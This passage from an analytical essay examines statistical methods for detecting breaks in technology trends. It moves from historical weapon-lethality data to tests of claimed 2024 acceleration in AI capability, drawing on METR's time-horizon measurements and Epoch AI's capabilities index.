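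Progress may have slowed. The curve passed 6.18 in about 1991, so every later weapon in the data must be below the curve. If the 120 weapons were evenly spaced, about four would date from after 1991. Four independent weapons would all fall below a correctly placed curve only once in 16 cases. But modern rifles are not independent designs. For example, many fire the same standard NATO cartridge, so their bullets and velocities are similar.

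The printed weapons also suggest that the shortfall is old. The Berdan rifle of 1870 was 0.38 below the curve and the M27 of 2008 was 0.36 below it, so weapons improved between those dates about as fast as the curve predicts. Two rifles cannot rule out a recent slowdown, but they are equally consistent with a curve that is too high throughout the modern period. Comparing all the weapons since 1870 with the curve would help to separate these explanations. A model with a break could also help if it allowed growth to slow, which model E does not.

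Kott and colleagues checked their forecast against the research under way at the time. They assumed a 10 per cent increase in muzzle velocity, a 70 per cent increase in effective range from computerised aiming, and an 80 per cent increase in bullet weight. With model B's weights, these add 0.08, 0.54 and 0.16, for a total of 0.78, just under the 0.80 they were looking for.

The close match is weaker support than it appears. In the preprint they considered increases in range of 50 to 100 per cent plausible, which would put the total between 0.65 and 0.95. They chose 70 per cent after calculating the target, at least in the order they present the argument. The check does show that a sixfold improvement needs no exotic weapon. It also shows that more than two-thirds of the expected gain depends on computerised aiming, so the forecast could fail badly if that technology performs worse than expected.

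### A fair hold-out test

A hold-out test can show whether a break model would have helped real forecasters only if the model uses no information from after the forecast date, including a break year chosen with later data. The published check of a forecast from 1900 used 1832 as the break, but a forecaster in 1900 would have had to identify that year from the weapons known by then.

If the weapons were evenly spaced in time, only about ten would date from 1832 to 1900. If the doubling time had really fallen from 58 years to 25 in 1832, a search for a kink would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting it by 1900. The usual rule excludes break dates in the last 15 per cent of the observations, so 1832 would not have been a candidate until about 1944. A forecaster using this method in 1900 would therefore have fitted a single line or put the break too early.

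A fair test would proceed as follows:

1. Fix one performance index for all the models, with weights that do not come from the later data.
2. Choose a forecast date, such as 1900, and remove every later weapon.
3. Apply a written rule to the remaining data to decide whether there is a break, when it occurred and which years to use for estimating growth.
4. Forecast the later weapons and record each error as a factor, so that a forecast twice the true value counts the same in every period.
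5. Do the same for the rivals, including a single line, a smooth accelerating curve and a random walk with drift.
6. Move the forecast date forward, repeat all the steps, and report the errors separately by forecast date and by how far ahead each forecast looked.

The third step matters most. If the rule finds no break in 1900, the break model must make the same forecast as the single line, even if the break becomes obvious by 1950. If the rule finds a false break in 1700, the error counts against the break model. The test then measures the whole method, including its false alarms and late detections, not the accuracy of a date chosen with hindsight.

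The forecasts should also include ranges. If a model's 95 per cent ranges contain only 60 per cent of later weapons, the ranges are too narrow, even if the central forecasts are good. Averaging over break years and allowing for new breaks may improve the ranges more than the central forecasts, so a test that scores only the average error could miss much of the benefit of these methods.

One technology can provide only a few independent results. Only six non-overlapping 32-year forecasts fit between 1800 and 2018, and if forecasts overlap, a single surprise, such as the arrival of automatic rifles, could dominate several of them. Farmer and Lafond dealt with the same problem by pooling forecasts for 53 technologies. To test whether break models improve forecasts in general, an analyst needs a similar collection and the same rule for finding breaks in every series.

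## The claimed 2024 acceleration in AI capability

Artificial intelligence offers a rare chance to check a claimed break against later data. Two organisations have reported that AI models improved faster from 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one index. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

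### METR's time horizon

A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it, not the time the AI takes. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then has each AI model try every task several times and fits a curve to the results:

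chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 1 and a horizon of one hour, a model completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also suggested that the horizon may have doubled every three to five months from 2024, but this estimate was based on only six models. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling times (METR, 2026).

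| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks (days) | Doubling time, revised tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

These figures are not a test for a break. METR recalculated the trend from a later starting point, and did not choose 2024 by searching the data or because of a particular event. On a smoothly accelerating curve, a later start always gives a shorter doubling time. The revised trend also rests on few models. Three are from before 2023, two are versions of GPT-4 from 2023, and about nine set records after that.

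METR compared an exponential trend with a hyperbolic one, which accelerates smoothly, and found that the exponential fitted much better. But that comparison used AI models released up to March 2025, before most of the fast growth.

### Epoch AI's search for a date

Epoch AI searched for a breakpoint in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Progress is measured in points per year, so a straight line on a chart with linear axes means steady progress.

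Epoch analysed 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 but fitted the trend only to the 17 that set a new record. It tried 5,000 dates for a kink and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The fitted slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year at that date. In Epoch's published scores, six of the 17 models come before it and eleven after.

Epoch resampled the data many times to measure the uncertainty. The 90 per cent interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later slope is between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. The same method applied to METR's time horizons put the break in October 2024, with growth 40 per cent faster afterwards.

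A line with a kink has a BIC of 47.0, counting the kink's date as one parameter, against 50.4 for a single straight line. The break statistic F is about 10, above the threshold of roughly 6.4 for a kink found by searching a long series. But about a quarter of each residual carries over to the next AI model, and allowing for that lowers F to about 6. The evidence against a single line is therefore suggestive but not overwhelming.

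The April 2024 breakpoint is five months before the first reasoning models, the usual explanation for the acceleration, and even the end of the interval, 19 August, comes before them. A likely reason for the early date is that Epoch's two lines had to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump in September, the joined lines could only fit it by steepening earlier.

### A known date or a smooth curve

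Epoch acknowledged that it did not compare the kink with smooth acceleration in that analysis, but its published scores allow the comparison. The table adds a quadratic curve, whose slope rises steadily, and two models with a break on 12 September 2024, the release date of o1-preview and o1-mini.

| Model of the 17 record scores | Parameters | Sum of squared residuals | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2 | 237 | 50.4 |
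| Smooth quadratic curve | 3 | 180 | 48.6 |
| Kink in April 2024, found by searching | 4 | 138 | 47.0 |
| Kink in September 2024 | 3 | 159 | 46.5 |
| Jump and change of slope in September 2024 | 4 | 133 | 46.3 |

The September date is not counted as a parameter because it comes from a known episode. This favours the September models, since people regard reasoning models as a turning point partly because scores rose after them. Counting the date would add 2.8 points to both September models and put them behind the April kink. Either way, the smooth curve trails the best break by little more than 2 points. The 17 scores favour some form of acceleration but do not establish whether it was sudden.

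The jump model also gives a smaller acceleration. Its slope rises from 8.3 to 13.5 points a year, a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.9, because a jump of almost 5 points accounts for part of the improvement.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* made a more thorough comparison in April 2026. It fitted eight curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch fitted the curves to early data, forecast later models' results, then added one more observation and repeated. Before running the comparison, it had chosen the error on forecasts up to six months ahead as its main score.

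For three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML a single line did best, but that index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could easily have gone undetected.

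Two features of this result weaken it as evidence for a break at a particular date. The ECI forecasts begin in June 2024, before there were any reasoning models, so the earliest forecasts could not test the reasoning trend. The result also splits models by type rather than by date. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the non-reasoning line continues until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, five months after the reasoning line begins. This looks more like a faster-improving technology overtaking a slower one than a single technology speeding up.

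In the update, the reasoning line rises 14 points a year, based on 13 models, and the other line rises 6, based on 10. The update starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and so leaves out the rapid gains of early 2022, which helps explain why the slope of 6 is lower than the 8.3 in the first analysis. In discussing the index's method, Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint allows.

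### A break near the end of the record

All these claims concern the last part of a short record. Epoch searched for a break only between the 10th and 90th percentiles of its dates, so it could not have found one in the final months of 2025.

Andrews's end-of-sample test avoids this limit by comparing the newest observations with earlier stretches of the same length, but it cannot estimate the new growth rate.

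Suppose an analyst had tried a simple version in December 2024, just after OpenAI released o1. The record then contained nine models from before September and two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1:

1. Fit a line to the first nine models.
2. Measure how far the two reasoning models are from it. They are 3.6 and 7.2 points above, so their squared distances add up to 65.
3. Do the same for each pair of neighbouring models among the first nine. There are eight such pairs.
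4. Count the pairs with a sum of at least 65. There is one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a sum of 71.

The p-value is one in eight, or 12.5 per cent, so the test would not have found a break. With only eight pairs, this is the smallest p-value above zero that the test could have given. The comparison also assumes that scores were equally noisy throughout. But Epoch warns that its estimates for pre-2023 models are very uncertain, and noise in the early scores makes a recent change look less unusual.

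The models are not independent either. OpenAI made 8 of the 11 record-setting models released after April 2024 and 10 of the 13 on the updated reasoning line. Some are closely related, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. A method that improves one model probably improves the next, so these 11 models provide less information than 11 separate designs would. Using only record-setting models adds to the problem, because a record can never fall. Epoch checked this in its April report by repeating the analysis with all the main numbered releases from three laboratories, and its broad conclusions held.

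A newer claim shows all these difficulties. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at one company. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's broader estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

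The estimated speed-up also depends on the form of the break. An online commenter, dprkay (2026), suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that Anthropic's larger Mythos models brought a jump, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The lasting speed-up would then be 63 per cent instead of 90 per cent.

Epoch's public scores cover all laboratories, so they cannot establish what happened at Anthropic, but they show how much the measured rate of progress depends on the endpoint. The highest score rose by 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from October 2025 to June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the record. No model had beaten Fable 5 by 13 August, when Epoch's table ends, so extending the second period to that date lowers its rate to 14.4 points a year and removes most of the apparent further acceleration.

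### Ceilings, tasks and scales

The most immediate criticism of METR's series is that its tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best models. None takes a human more than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much results near this ceiling depend on the choice of curve and tasks. METR (2026) put the model's horizon at about 12 hours after correcting a mistake that had inflated recent estimates by up to a quarter. Other reasonable curves lowered the figure by up to 35 per cent. Leaving out the public tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. METR replies that reasonable alternatives mostly stay within its wide confidence intervals,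 and that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

The new tasks in METR's January revision lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. Both changes make the trend steeper. METR also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the set of models changed along with the tasks. It considers the new tasks an improvement but accepts that they may measure a slightly different quantity.

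METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the other 26 would take them. METR (2026) reports a colleague's warning that systematic errors in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

Overstating the length of the long tasks by a factor of two could explain the acceleration up to November 2025. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling every 113 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.5 were 160 minutes, the doubling time would be 193 days, almost exactly the long-run rate. Explaining the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 in the same way would require an overstatement by a factor of 3.5.

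*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included several sources of error in the human times, such as failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The horizons shifted considerably, but the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The check could not cover the possibility that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

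The time-horizon scale could also produce a bend in the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth in 2024 may come from the scale. But the scale cannot explain the later data, because the horizon has kept growing quickly beyond 30 minutes, where Fithian found a nearly constant relation between human task time and difficulty for AI.

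The acceleration may exist only for tasks that a computer can mark. Companies train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, and both METR and Epoch rely heavily on them to measure capability. The two series could therefore share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measures would be. Epoch accepts that progress may not have sped up as much where success is harder to verify.

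Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that AI's performance on real work is very different from what the two measures suggest. At 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from the measures are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The OpenAI figures also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. This is a serious objection to using the trend to predict what AI can do at work, but it provides little evidence about a break in 2024, because a few months of data from 2026 cannot show how fast performance on real work improved before and after 2024.

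METR has since widened its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff did not judge any AI-designed evaluation useful.

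### Models released after the claims

METR raised the possibility of a faster trend in March 2025, so later models can test it with data that weren't available at the time. The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes and compares growth at the long-run doubling time of 196 days with growth at a doubling time of four months, the middle of the range suggested at the time. All horizons are in minutes.

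| Model | Release | Forecast, 196 days | Forecast, four months | Measured | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 72 | 80 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 107 | 152 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 158 | 283 | 320 | 170–729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 204 | 428 | 719 | not stated |

The faster trend forecasts every model better than the long-run trend does, but it is still too slow. For the first three models, the long-run forecast is just below the interval, but only on the revised tasks. On the original tasks, these models scored 94, 138 and 289 minutes, and their wider intervals all include the long-run forecast. The intervals also overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models, because all the models are tested on the same tasks. Together, the results support faster growth after March 2025, but not a precise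 rate.

The test of Epoch's claim uses the four models that set records in 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The forecasts below use only the 17 earlier scores. The last method has no break. It starts from the latest record before 2026 and adds the average growth since 2021, as in a random walk with drift. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error.

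| Forecasting method | Forecast for 9 June 2026 | Typical miss over four models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 156.9 | 5.0 |
| Kink in April 2024 | 162.9 | 0.9 |
| Smooth quadratic curve | 163.4 | 0.8 |
| Jump and change of slope in September 2024 | 161.1 | 1.5 |
| Latest record plus average growth | 161.0 | 1.5 |

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June. The single line is far off, so progress did not return to the old trend, and Epoch's claim passes its first test. But the kinked line and the smooth curve are equally accurate, and the method without a break is nearly as accurate. Epoch has also recalculated the index since, moving some earlier records by about a point, so smaller gaps mean little.

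The weeks after June favour the slower forecasts. On 13 August the record was still 162.5, compared with forecasts of 165.7 from the kinked line, 166.6 from the smooth curve and 163.3 from the method without a break. Nine weeks without a new record is not evidence of a slowdown, because records arrive irregularly and 162.5 is still within the 90 per cent range around Epoch's updated trend.

More data should eventually show whether the kinked line or the smooth curve fits better. At the end of 2027, the kinked line gives a score of 187 and the smooth curve gives 194, a gap several times the typical error in 2026.
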